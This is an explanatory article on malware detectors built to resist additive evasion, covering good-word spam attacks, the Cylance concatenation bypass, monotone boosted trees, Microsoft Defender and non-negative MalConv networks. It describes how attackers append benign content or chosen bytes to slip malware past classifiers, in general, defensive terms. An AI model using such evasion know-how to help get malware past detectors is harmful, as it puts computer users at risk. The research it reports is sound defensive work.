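# Malware classifiers that added content cannot fool: monotone, non-negative, bounded-weight and certified detectors

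## How added content evades a malware classifier

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal passwords or encrypt a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus products have long looked for signatures, the fingerprints of known malware. Most vendors now also use machine learning. They train a classifier on large collections of malicious and benign files and use it to judge files that no analyst has seen. The classifier weighs signs of malware against signs of harmless software, so an attacker can make a malicious file pass as benign by adding material typical of harmless software. An *additive attack* is any change that adds bytes, strings, code or permissions and leaves everything already in the file in place. Since 2018, several research groups have built classifiers on which additive attacks provably fail, either at any size or below some stated size.

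### From a file to a verdict

A static detector examines a file without running it. BlackBerry (2019), the maker of the Cylance antivirus products, explains that a parser usually extracts measurable properties, called features, from the file, and an algorithm then uses them to classify it. The features depend on the type of file. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) lists, among others, the libraries and functions that a Windows program imports, the structural paths inside a PDF, and an Android app's permissions and API calls (its uses of functions that the Android platform provides). Developers commonly fix a vocabulary of several thousand such strings during training and represent each file as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each string present. The fixed procedure that converts a file into these numbers is called the *feature map*. Some detectors do not use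 hand-picked features. MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, takes up to 2.1 million raw bytes and learns which patterns matter.

Either way, the model outputs a maliciousness score, and the detector flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest model is linear. Each feature has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the features present. Suppose the threshold is 3.0 and training has produced the weights below (the numbers are invented). The first three features belong to a piece of malware, and the attacker adds the other three.

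| Feature | Weight | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Code that writes into another program's memory | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| Code that restarts the program at every boot | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| Import of an encryption library | +1.0 | 4.5 |
| *Added:* a software company's copyright notice | −0.8 | 3.7 |
| *Added:* import of a printing library | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| *Added:* the text of a help menu | −0.5 | 2.6 |

The detector flags the malware at a score of 4.5. After three additions the score is 2.6 and the malware passes, with all of its malicious features still there. The negative weights help the model make fewer mistakes on ordinary files, because copyright notices and help menus are more common in legitimate software. The weights become a liability only when someone adds those features on purpose.

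Neural networks are less transparent than this, but many start with the same sum. Herzog and colleagues point out that when the input is a row of ones and zeros, the first layer of a standard network adds up one column of learned weights for each feature present. Some of these weights are negative, so an added feature can cancel a malicious feature's contribution before it reaches the later layers.

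### Good words

The idea comes from attacks on spam filters. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two common types of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users: a naive Bayes filter, which estimates how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and a maximum entropy filter, now better known as logistic regression. Both filters add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the total with a threshold, so a spammer can lower the score by appending "good" words, which have negative weights.

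The number of words a spammer must add depends on what the spammer can find out about the filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, because so much spam already contained them that the filters had learned to treat them as signs of spam. Words far more frequent in ordinary English text than in spam worked much better, and a spammer can choose them without any contact with the filter. With the best word list for each filter, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 got half past maximum entropy.

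A spammer who can send test messages does better still. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and swaps words between them until it has two messages that differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. It then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that the filter only just blocks. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. The procedure used 3,000 to 4,300 test messages to find lists of good words, and adding 59 words from the list for naive Bayes, or 20 from the list for maximum entropy, got half of the blocked spam through. A more elaborate version, which ranks the words by strength, cut these numbers to 29 and 9 but needed more than 60,000 test messages. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool in this way, because it put very large negative weights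 on some words. A single word could provide 63% of the weight needed to get a typical spam message through.

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filter often on messages that already contained the attack. This works as long as the defender retrains faster than spammers find new words, which they assumed and hoped would happen. An attacker who knows the filter's weights needs very few words. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) attacked two logistic regression filters whose weights they knew. Every spam message got past one filter after 7 added words and past the other after 4.

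Commercial malware detectors had the same problem. In July 2019, two researchers at the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's engine by appending strings from a computer game. They reported success on all ten of the leading malware programs from that May and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported rate as about 85% and Cylance's internal figure as 50%. BlackBerry denied that the bypass was universal, but confirmed the flaw and issued a fix within days.

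### Why attackers add

Attackers must change malware without stopping it from working, which makes adding content far easier than altering or removing it. Fleshman and colleagues note that changing an arbitrary byte of an executable will most likely break it. Removing a suspicious feature means finding the code responsible and writing something else that does the same job. In contrast, the Windows executable format allows extra sections that the program never uses, and a detector cannot always tell that a section is unused. The attacker need not understand the malware or have written it. The CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could apply the Cylance bypass to any executable they could obtain. Attackers can also add a digital signature, which most classifiers treat as evidence that a file is benign. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonate registered businesses,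 obtain trusted signing certificates and sign their malware.

Fleshman and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on PDF detectors in which nine of ten works used additions only. They give a plain economic reason for studying this attacker: while the cheap method works, nobody has cause to pay for a dearer one. (Attackers can also remove or disguise content, and a defence against additions pushes them that way.)

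Some attacks in the research literature don't involve a real file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the *feature space*, which holds the numbers that the classifier receives, from the *problem space*, which holds working files. An attack in feature space edits the numbers directly. There may be no program that has the resulting numbers, and in general no formula converts numbers back into a program. A real attacker must edit the file, and the edit may change more than the intended feature. Code transplanted from a harmless app to gain one useful feature brings others with it, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, and some of those may raise the score.

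"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" lists four things that a problem-space attack has to specify: which edits are available, how the attacker checks that the program still behaves as before, whether the result would look plausible to a human analyst, and whether it survives preprocessing. Grosse and colleagues evaded an Android classifier by adding entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. The app still works, but a scanner that first strips out unused permissions would undo the attack.

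Some feature vectors don't correspond to any real file, so a high attack success rate in feature space may overstate the danger. A defender's proof still holds, because if no vector with added features can evade the classifier, neither can the ones that correspond to real files.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box attacker* knows the model and its weights and can pick the additions that lower the score most. A query-only attacker can submit files and see the verdict, or sometimes the score. According to Microsoft, malware authors have traditionally done a version of this by testing new builds offline against antivirus products until one gets through. Moving the classifier to the vendor's servers lets the vendor see those tests, but it doesn't remove the negative weights.

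### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious files and 90 of 9,000 benign ones. Its *detection rate*, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of malware it flags, here 90%. Its *false positive rate* is the share of benign files it flags, here 1%. Lowering the threshold, the score above which a file is flagged, raises both. The *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, and it summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a high AUC can still detect malware poorly at the very low false positive rates that antivirus products need.

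*F1* is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged files that are malware (here 900 of 990, or 91%). In this example, F1 is 0.90. F1 depends on how common malware is in the test set, so values from different datasets are not comparable. With 100 malicious files and 9,900 benign ones, the same detector at the same threshold would score 0.62.

The *evasion rate*, which Herzog and colleagues call the attack success rate, counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and additions make it label 720 of those 900 benign, the evasion rate is 80%, and detection under attack falls to 18%. The choice of denominator matters a good deal for hardened detectors, because one that catches only 10 of 1,000 malicious files, and still catches all 10 under attack, has an evasion rate of zero but is nearly useless.

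### Monotone classifiers

The linear example suggests a remedy: forbid negative weights. More generally, a *monotone classifier* is one whose maliciousness score never falls when any input feature rises. Write z for a malicious file, z′ for the same file after an addition, φ for the feature map, f for the score and τ for the threshold. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) rests on two premises:

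1. Additions never lower a feature: φ(z′) ≥ φ(z) in every coordinate.
2. The score never falls when a feature rises: if x′ ≥ x in every coordinate, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

If the detector flagged the original file, then f(φ(z)) ≥ τ. By the premises, f(φ(z′)) ≥ f(φ(z)), so f(φ(z′)) ≥ τ and the detector also flags the modified file.

This argument holds no matter how much content the attacker adds or how cleverly they choose it, even for a white-box attacker with unlimited time. It does not cover malware that the detector missed to begin with, or attackers who remove content.

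In practice, designers have to choose features and models that satisfy both premises. A list of strings marked present or absent satisfies premise 1, because a string already in the file is still there after an addition. The proportion of a file's bytes that are zero violates it, because appending non-zero bytes lowers that proportion. A linear model satisfies premise 2 exactly when none of its weights is negative, and designers can make neural networks and decision trees satisfy it by constraining them during training.

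Monotonicity alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that gives every file the same score is monotone. The harder part is to keep detecting malware, and the invented weights show why some detection is lost. For example, a legitimate remote-support tool might write into other programs' memory (+2.0), restart at boot (+1.5) and contain a copyright notice (−0.8). Its score of 2.7 is below the threshold of 3.0. Setting the negative weights to zero raises the score to 3.5, which makes the tool a false positive. The developer can correct this by raising the threshold to 4.0, and the classifier still catches the malware in the table, which scores 4.5. But it now misses malware that has only the first two of those features, because that also scores 3.5.

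### Three kinds of promise

If a classifier is monotone and added content cannot lower any of its features, no amount of added content will help malware evade it. Other defences give weaker guarantees, or guarantees that cover a different set of changes.

A *certificate* is a proof, for one given file, that no change in a stated *perturbation set* alters the verdict. If the set consists of all changes up to some size, the *certified radius* is the largest size the proof covers. Even the original linear model has a small certified radius for the malware. If its only negative weights are the three in the table, two additions can subtract at most 1.4, which leaves a score of 3.1 and a correct verdict. The certified radius is two additions, because a third can change the verdict. If the perturbation set also includes removals, the radius is zero, because deleting just the first feature lowers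 the score to 2.5.

Such a calculation is seldom practical for complicated models, so researchers often use *smoothing*, in which the detector classifies many altered or partial copies of a file and decides by vote. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) randomly changes groups of features and puts a statistical confidence interval around the vote. Its guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it covers only changes within a certified radius. Such a certificate can cover edits and deletions that the monotone argument does not. Its weakness is the size limit, because an attacker who appends junk to a file has little reason to stop at the certified radius.

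The weakest guarantee is that evasion takes more changes. If a designer lets no weight in the example fall below −0.2, the attacker needs eight additions instead of three, provided enough harmless features exist. Lowd and Meek tried something similar when they retrained their maximum entropy filter to keep its weights small. Each attack then required 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Cylance's 2019 fix offered the same kind of protection. It removed the features most open to tampering and strengthened the model to detect when certain features weighed too heavily. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and to make similar tricks more laborious to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering."

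## Monotone boosted trees for Windows programs

A linear model weighs each feature separately, so it cannot learn that two features together mean something different from either one alone. Decision trees can. A decision tree sorts files by checking one feature at a time, for example whether a program imports an encryption library, and every file ends in a leaf that holds a number. One small tree is a poor classifier, so *gradient boosting* trains hundreds or thousands of them in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees still make. The score of a file x is a weighted sum of leaf values:

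f(x) = β₁b₁(x) + β₂b₂(x) + … + βₘbₘ(x)

Here m is the number of trees, b₁(x) is the value of the leaf that the file reaches in the first tree, and so on. The weights β are positive.

Training grows a tree by repeatedly splitting one leaf into two, each time choosing the split that most reduces the error on the training files. Adding content to a file can lower the score the resulting trees give it, as it can with a linear model that has negative weights.

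### How training enforces the constraint

The widely used boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost let a developer require that the score never fall when a chosen feature rises. They enforce this by restricting which splits a tree may make. Credit-risk modellers commonly put such constraints on variables like debt ratios, according to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025).

Suppose a training set, again with invented numbers, has 1,000 files and two yes-or-no features, which record whether a file writes into another program's memory and whether it imports an encryption library. Some ransomware has only the second feature. Many legitimate remote-support tools have both, because they control other programs and encrypt their connections. Each leaf's value is the share of its training files that are malicious. Boosting libraries use a different scale, but the same rules apply.

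| Features in the file | Files | Malicious | Score, ordinary tree | Score, monotone tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Encryption library only | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Memory writing only | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Training first splits the files on memory writing. Of the 600 files without it, 20% are malicious, compared with 60% of the 400 files with it. The constraint permits this split because the branch with the higher feature value has the higher score.

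Among the 400 files that write into other programs' memory, splitting on the encryption library would give 0.90 to files without the library and 0.30 to files with it. An ordinary tree makes this split, so an attacker can move malware from the 0.90 leaf to the 0.30 leaf by importing an encryption library. A monotone tree does not allow this split; in XGBoost, the source file *split_evaluator.h* assigns a gain of minus infinity to any split that violates the monotone constraint, so training never picks it. All 400 files stay in one leaf with a value of 0.60.

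The 600 files without memory writing are harder to handle. Splitting them on the encryption library gives 0.10 to files without it and 0.70 to files with it, which is the right order, but malware in the 0.70 leaf could then lower its score to 0.60 by adding code that writes into another program's memory. The tree as a whole can therefore break the order even when each split follows it. A comment in *test monotonic contraints*, a test file from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this problem and the usual solution. At every split, training takes the midpoint of the two branch values, here (0.20 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.40, and passes it down as a bound. No later leaf in the lower branch may exceed 0.40, and none in the higher branch may fall below it. The leaf that would have held 0.70 therefore gets 0.40. The split is still worth making because it cuts the squared error in its branch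 from 96 to 75, though without the bound the error would have fallen to 66.

These rules make the whole tree monotone. If an addition to a malicious file lowers no feature, the original and modified files follow the same path down the tree until a split separates them, and there the modified file must go to the higher branch. Every leaf in that branch is at or above the midpoint, and every leaf in the other branch is at or below it, so the modified file cannot end up with a lower value. The same holds for every tree, so the sum of the trees with positive weights cannot be lower for the modified file either.

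The guarantee holds only if every feature that an attacker can raise is constrained. A constraint on one feature applies only while the others stay the same, as described in scikit-learn's documentation, so an addition that raises both a constrained and an unconstrained feature can still lower the score. Some library settings also break the guarantee. LightGBM can fit a linear model in each leaf instead of a single number, but it then enforces the constraints only when choosing splits, not when fitting the linear models.

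The midpoint is a stricter bound than monotonicity requires. In the example, the leaf for files with only an encryption library could safely hold 0.60, the value on the other side of the first split. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, proposed two looser methods, which set only the bounds a tree needs and update them as it grows. They tested the methods on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their best method reduced the error measure used in training by up to 1% early on and by about 0.1% at its best point. The gain is small, but they constrained only three features, and a malware detector has to constrain all of them. LightGBM now offers two looser methods, but still defaults to the basic one, which "over-constrains the predictions" according to its documentation.

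However, no method can recover the refused split. The monotone scores that minimize squared error on the table are 0.10 for files with neither feature and 0.62 for all others. A monotone model that sees only these two features cannot rank remote-support tools below the malware they resemble. As XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* describes, the constraint sometimes rules out every candidate split, and the tree then stops growing early.

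### Features that an attacker cannot cheaply lower

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained monotone XGBoost models on Windows programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Their data covered 2011 to 2014 and contained 1.1 million programs, 5.7 million scans and 200,000 features. The features describe both the file itself and its behavior in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does when it runs.

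The constraint is useful only for features that an attacker cannot easily lower. Incer and colleagues therefore judged, for each of 13 categories, whether an attacker could easily switch its features on or off without risking damage to the malware. They dropped features that an attacker can easily switch both ways. If an attacker can easily switch a feature off but not on, the designer can reverse it, so that 1 means absent. They kept all or part of eight categories, about 100,000 features in total.

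| Feature | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imported libraries | Keep, with one feature per library however the program loads it | Extra imports are trivial, but removing one means finding another way to do the same job |
| Operations on files, processes and registry keys | Keep, with counts recoded as "at least 2, 4, 8 …" | Extra operations are easy, but the malware may need the existing ones |
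| Packers, which hide a program's contents | Keep a single feature for "any packer" | Swapping packers is easy, but giving them up exposes the malware |
| Signatures from trusted companies | Keep, but reversed: one means "not signed by this company" | Stripping a signature is easy, but obtaining one should be infeasible |
| Header metadata, section hashes, entropy | Drop | Easy to change |
| IP addresses | Drop | Attackers can use a proxy or move to another host |
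| Names of mutexes, which some malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice | Drop | Easy to change or remove |
| Sequences of Windows API calls | Drop | One extra call can break a sequence |

They also kept a warning flag from Symantec for programs that few users have run. An attacker can clear it only by getting the program onto many machines. The finished trees used this flag more often than any other feature, ahead of the packer feature.

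Their analysis assumes a white-box attacker who can make any number of these easy changes. The guarantee still depends on the judgements in the table. Incer and colleagues concede that an attacker could probably replace an imported function, and claim only that doing so might not be trivial. Using the sandbox features also means assuming that malware behaves in the sandbox as it would on a victim's computer. Yin's *Detecting Mimicry Attacks in Windows Malware* (2023) points out that malware sometimes detects the virtual environment and stops its malicious activity.

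Yin also uses the API calls that Incer and colleagues discarded. An ordinary sequence feature records consecutive calls, so an attacker can switch it off by inserting a harmless call between them. Yin's features instead record the relative order of calls. If a program opens a process and later writes to its memory, extra calls in between do not change that order. Yin then constrains or removes the features most typical of harmless software, and reports minimal loss of accuracy on unmodified files. Because the method constrains only some features, it does not prove that inserted calls cannot lower the score.

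Monotone models are also useful for monitoring programs as they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies one to a program's execution log, so each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. A detector on a user's computer can therefore act as soon as that probability reaches the threshold, since nothing the program does later could reverse the result.

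### The test on later files

Because an antivirus classifier learns from old files and has to judge new ones, Incer and colleagues sorted the scans by date and chose five cut-off dates. For each date, they trained on 500,000 randomly chosen earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. A program counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. The training labels used only information available at the cut-off, while the test labels could use later scans. They compared a monotone classifier on the reduced features with an ordinary XGBoost classifier on all the features. Each had 1,000 trees, at most five levels deep, and a target false positive rate of 1%.

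| Cut-off date | Monotone: detection (false positives) | Ordinary: detection (false positives) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2013 | 57.1% (1.02%) | 68.1% (0.92%) | 11.0 |
| 28 July 2013 | 76.8% (0.78%) | 85.0% (0.81%) | 8.3 |
| 18 November 2013 | 61.6% (1.10%) | 73.7% (0.91%) | 12.2 |
| 3 February 2014 | 56.7% (0.99%) | 69.3% (1.05%) | 12.6 |
| 3 June 2014 | 57.2% (1.08%) | 76.9% (0.90%) | 19.7 |
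| Average | 61.9% (1.0%) | 74.6% (0.9%) | 12.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the loss as "approximately 13%", which means percentage points. In relative terms, the monotone classifier caught 17% less malware than the ordinary one. The share of malware missed rose by half, from 25.4% to 38.1%. The gap between the classifiers ranged from 8 points at the second date to almost 20 at the last.

Incer and colleagues call the 13 points the cost of security, but their monotone classifier had about half as many features as the ordinary one and was also constrained in how it used them. They report no ordinary classifier trained on the reduced features, so their results can't show how much of the loss came from each change. Better-designed features could recover some of the loss if it came mostly from the discarded features, but they would help much less if it came mostly from the constraint.

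The monotone classifier became less accurate over time, as the ordinary one did, and both needed regular retraining. When trained on data up to March 2013, the monotone classifier detected only 44% of the malware in the June 2014 test, at a false positive rate of 4.6%. The ordinary classifier detected 47%, at a false positive rate of 3.8%.

In another test, Incer and colleagues ignored dates and divided 200,000 programs at random into training and test sets. The monotone classifier detected only about 50% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.81. This is surprisingly lower than in the time-ordered test, since random splits usually produce better results by letting a classifier train on files from the same period as the test files. The much smaller training set may explain part of the difference. The time-ordered test also counted scans rather than programs, and VirusTotal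 had scanned some programs several times, so the classifier may have trained on some of the test programs.

Neither test included an attack. For the monotone classifier, Incer and colleagues rely on the proof. For ordinary classifiers, they cite Zhong and colleagues, who found on the same data that an attacker who knew the model could evade it by changing five features on average.

The files are more than a decade old. More recently, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* combined monotone classifiers with a purpose-built feature map.

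### Why holding down false positives costs detection

The constraint reduces accuracy in a way that more training data cannot fix. A legitimate program's installer and a malicious downloader may both download files, write them to system folders and set a registry key so that a program starts at boot. If the installer also carries a trusted company's signature, an ordinary classifier can use it to tell the two apart.

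Suppose a monotone model has a feature that equals one when a file has such a signature. The installer then has every suspicious feature of the downloader plus the signature, so the model must score it at least as high as the downloader. No threshold can flag the downloader and clear the installer, regardless of the number of trees or the quality of the training data.

This lowers the detection rate. Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious files, including 200 of these downloaders, and 10,000 benign files, including 150 of these installers. The vendor tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, or 100 files. Flagging the downloaders would mean flagging all 150 installers, which already exceeds the limit. The vendor has to raise the threshold above the installers' score, which misses all 200 downloaders. The detection rate cannot exceed 80%, even if the model classifies every other file correctly.

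The reversed signature features of Incer and colleagues avoid this problem. The feature "not signed by this company" is one for the downloader and zero for the installer. Neither file has all the features of the other, so a monotone model may score the installer lower. This is safe only if attackers can't get the signature. Incer and colleagues listed a signer only if it had signed at least 100 benign programs in the training data and no malicious ones, and they then checked each name by hand. Setting up a company and obtaining a new certificate doesn't help a criminal, because the new company is not on the list, but stealing a listed company's signing key would help a lot.

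A monotone model can use evidence that a file is harmless, as long as attackers cannot fake it. Attackers can fake most of the evidence of this kind that ordinary classifiers use, for example by copying a copyright notice or importing a printing library.

### Running monotone and ordinary models together

Incer and colleagues also tested using both classifiers together, flagging a file if either one does. This combination will still flag any malware that the monotone classifier catches, no matter what content is added, but malware that only the ordinary classifier catches can still evade detection after additions. The combination also raises every false alarm that either classifier raises, so both need stricter thresholds than they would alone to keep the total down.

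At the November 2013 date, the monotone classifier in one such pair detected 55.9% of the malware and the ordinary one detected 69.4%. Together they detected 72.9% at a false positive rate of 1.1%, about as much as the ordinary classifier alone. Added content could not hide the 55.9% that the monotone classifier flagged, but the other 17 percentage points were open to attack. With a stricter monotone classifier, the pair detected 72.2% at a slightly lower false positive rate, but the protected share fell to 37.2%.

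Across all five dates, pairs of an ordinary and a monotone classifier with a total false positive rate of about 1% detected 75.2% of the malware on average, and added content could not prevent detection of 56.0% of all the malware. The ordinary classifier alone averaged 74.6%, with no protection against additions, and the monotone classifier alone averaged 61.9%, all of it protected. Pairing them therefore recovers the whole loss on unmodified malware but lowers protected detection by about 6 points. That looks like the better choice for a vendor whose customers face both careless and careful attackers. Yin uses a similar arrangement, pairing a model trained without restrictions with one that limits the influence of harmless features.

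### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and credits Incer and colleagues with the idea. Its first models were logistic regressions, which are linear, not boosted trees. By 2019 it was using three monotone classifiers against different kinds of attack. Microsoft said one of them "uniquely" blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month, but with that figure it gave no false positive rate or explanation of how it counted.

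Its main example is LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and hit several industrial companies. The attackers had signed at least one variant with a certificate from a trusted authority. Microsoft's monotone models ignored the certificate and, according to the company, could identify attacks that would otherwise have gone undetected. This differs from the reversed features of Incer and colleagues. A model that ignores all certificates can't be fooled by a fraudulent one, but it also can't use a genuine one to clear the installer in the example above.

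Microsoft acknowledged that the monotone models detected less malware overall than unconstrained ones, and it kept all the older models running alongside them. Microsoft's *Inside out*, an overview of Defender's components, describes them as part of a cloud service that classifies suspicious files from a description sent by the user's computer. The service combines many models through *stacking*, in which another classifier uses their outputs to make the final classification.

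Microsoft also called its monotone models key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance. Each monotone model resists added strings, but a stacked combination of monotone and unconstrained models may not. Added strings can lower the unconstrained models' scores, and the final classifier may then clear the file even though the monotone models still rate it as malicious. Incer and colleagues avoided this with a rule that labels a file malicious whenever the monotone classifier flags it. In its account, Microsoft does not explain how its final classifier resolves such disagreements, so the proof for the individual monotone models does not extend to Defender's verdict.

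## Non-negative networks that read raw bytes

Boosted trees work from a list of features that someone has chosen. A neural network can learn its own features from a file's raw bytes, and if its weights are zero or positive, its score can be monotone too. The simplest case is logistic regression, which flags a file when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0

Each x is one if the file has that feature and zero otherwise, the w's are learned weights, and b is a learned constant called the bias. If no weight is negative, the bias must be negative, or the model would flag every file. The model is then the same as the linear model from earlier, with |b| as the threshold, and a file with no features counts as benign.

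Fleshman and colleagues explain that training pushes the weights of benign features towards zero. Training still uses benign files to set the bias, but their features no longer count as evidence that a file is benign. On the 2006 and 2007 spam collections, adding a few words had always fooled the ordinary filters, but adding words could not help a message evade the non-negative ones. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second.

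### How MalConv classifies a file

Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, introduced MalConv, which applies four steps to a Windows program:

1. **Embedding.** A learned lookup table replaces each byte with eight numbers. The network doesn't use the byte's own value, because the same byte can be part of an instruction, a piece of text or an icon, and 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200.
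2. **Gated convolution.** The network divides the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each. A filter computes two weighted sums of the numbers in the window. As described in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), one sum passes through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and the other through a sigmoid, which squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The filter's output is the product of the two.
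3. **Global max pooling.** For each filter, the network keeps only the largest output from any window, which reduces the whole file to 128 numbers.
4. **Dense layer.** The network combines these numbers into a probability that the file is malware, and flags the file if the probability is at least 0.5.

The input has a fixed length of 2,100,000 bytes, or 4,200 windows. MalConv pads the end of shorter files with a special value and ignores any bytes past the limit in longer ones.

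Raff and colleagues chose max pooling for two reasons unrelated to attackers. The parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order, so the network should respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. Most of a malicious file may also be harmless, particularly when someone has injected malware into a legitimate program. If the network averaged its responses across all windows of bytes, thousands of uninformative windows would obscure a strong response that occurs only once.

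Fleshman and colleagues built the non-negative version, MalConv+, by training the network in the usual way but setting any negative weight in any layer to zero after every update. The network also needs a single output. Many classifiers have one output per class and compare them with the softmax function, but added content could then raise the benign output even if all the weights were non-negative.

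### Attacks with appended bytes

Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv and MalConv+ on 2 million files and tested them on 80,000. They did the same with a simpler "n-gram" model, a logistic regression whose features record whether particular six-byte sequences occur anywhere in the file. They started from the million most common sequences, and training gave about 67,000 of them a non-zero weight.

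Fleshman and colleagues tested MalConv with a white-box attack devised by Kreuk and colleagues, which adds an unused section to the program and fills it with chosen bytes. Bytes are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually. Instead, the attack calculates how to shift each added byte's embedding, the eight numbers that represent it, to lower the score. It then picks the byte whose embedding is closest to the result. Fleshman's team ran the attack on 1,000 malicious files, with added sections of various sizes.

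The attack evaded MalConv on 95.4% of the files. It failed on the other 4.6% because MalConv had given them a malware probability so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to exactly 1, which made the gradient zero. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could get around this by removing the final sigmoid before calculating the changes. Adding the 41 most benign sequences was enough to evade the n-gram model every time.

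The attack evaded MalConv+ on only 0.6% of the files, and added sequences never evaded the non-negative n-gram model. On unmodified files, the four models performed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 0.913 | 97.2% | 0.981 |
| MalConv+ | 89.4% | 0.908 | 88.8% | 0.953 |
| N-gram | 95.5% | 0.926 | 98.7% | 0.996 |
| Non-negative n-gram | 91.1% | 0.915 | 88.5% | 0.955 |

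The loss is almost entirely in detection. MalConv missed 2.8% of the malware and MalConv+ missed 11.2%. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus vendors would rather miss some malware than raise false alarms. But the constraint did not reduce false alarms. Judging by the figures, all four models wrongly flagged roughly 8 to 10% of benign files. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Incer and colleagues aimed for with their monotone trees, all four would detect less malware than the table shows.

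Fleshman and colleagues also suggest running an ordinary model most of the time and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack. This would avoid the loss when there is no attack, but it protects users only if the vendor notices an attack. The rule of Incer and colleagues doesn't depend on the vendor noticing, because it flags a file whenever the monotone model does.

### Why 0.6% of the files got through

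Fleshman and colleagues had expected an evasion rate of zero, and they traced the successful evasions to padding. Malicious files in the training data were probably smaller on average than benign ones, so they had more padding, and both versions of MalConv learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. Appended bytes replace padding, which removes that sign. The evasions happened only with small files, when the added section made up half of the resulting file. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

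Max pooling complicates this explanation. Windows that contain only padding are identical, and the network keeps only the largest output, so one such window has the same effect as thousands. Doubling the size of a small file would normally leave many of these windows in place. However, appending always changes the window where the file's last bytes meet the padding. A new section also needs an entry in the program's header, so the attack changes some existing bytes. Either of these changes seems a more likely cause than the total amount of padding.

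Fleshman and colleagues propose fixing this by setting all eight numbers for the padding value to zero. They don't report testing this, but it should work if the embedding and the filter weights are non-negative, as they are when the constraint applies to every layer. Padding then adds nothing to a filter's weighted sums and a real byte adds zero or more, so replacing padding with any byte cannot lower the output of any window.

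### What the guarantee covers

With the padding fixed, appending bytes to a file can't lower its score. Each filter output depends on a single window. Appended bytes leave the earlier full windows unchanged, can only raise the output of the window where the file ends, and may create new windows. The largest output of each filter therefore stays the same or rises, and so does the score, because all the weights after the pooling step are non-negative.

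The argument doesn't extend to other changes:

- **Replaced bytes.** A different byte in an existing window can lower the filter outputs for that window. This matters because MalConv relies heavily on the header at the start of the file. Raff and colleagues found that 58 to 61% of the regions it used were in the header. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) describes an attack that changes only a few tens of header bytes to evade the ordinary MalConv. Non-negative weights offer no guarantee against such an attack.
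- **Insertions.** Fleshman and colleagues expected their defence to hold if an attacker inserted bytes between functions instead of at the end. The fixed windows make this doubtful. Inserting 100 bytes moves everything after them to a different position within its window, and a filter may respond weakly to a familiar pattern that has shifted or been split between two windows. The non-negative n-gram model copes better, since an insertion breaks only the few sequences that span the insertion point.
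- **The length limit.** Content inserted early in a file can push malicious code past the point where MalConv stops reading. Raff and colleagues criticised an earlier detector, which read only the first 256 kilobytes, because malware could evade it by growing large and placing its harmful part at the end. MalConv has the same weakness at about 2 megabytes. Its successor, MalConv2, raises the limit to 16 megabytes, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024), which makes this trick more cumbersome but still possible.

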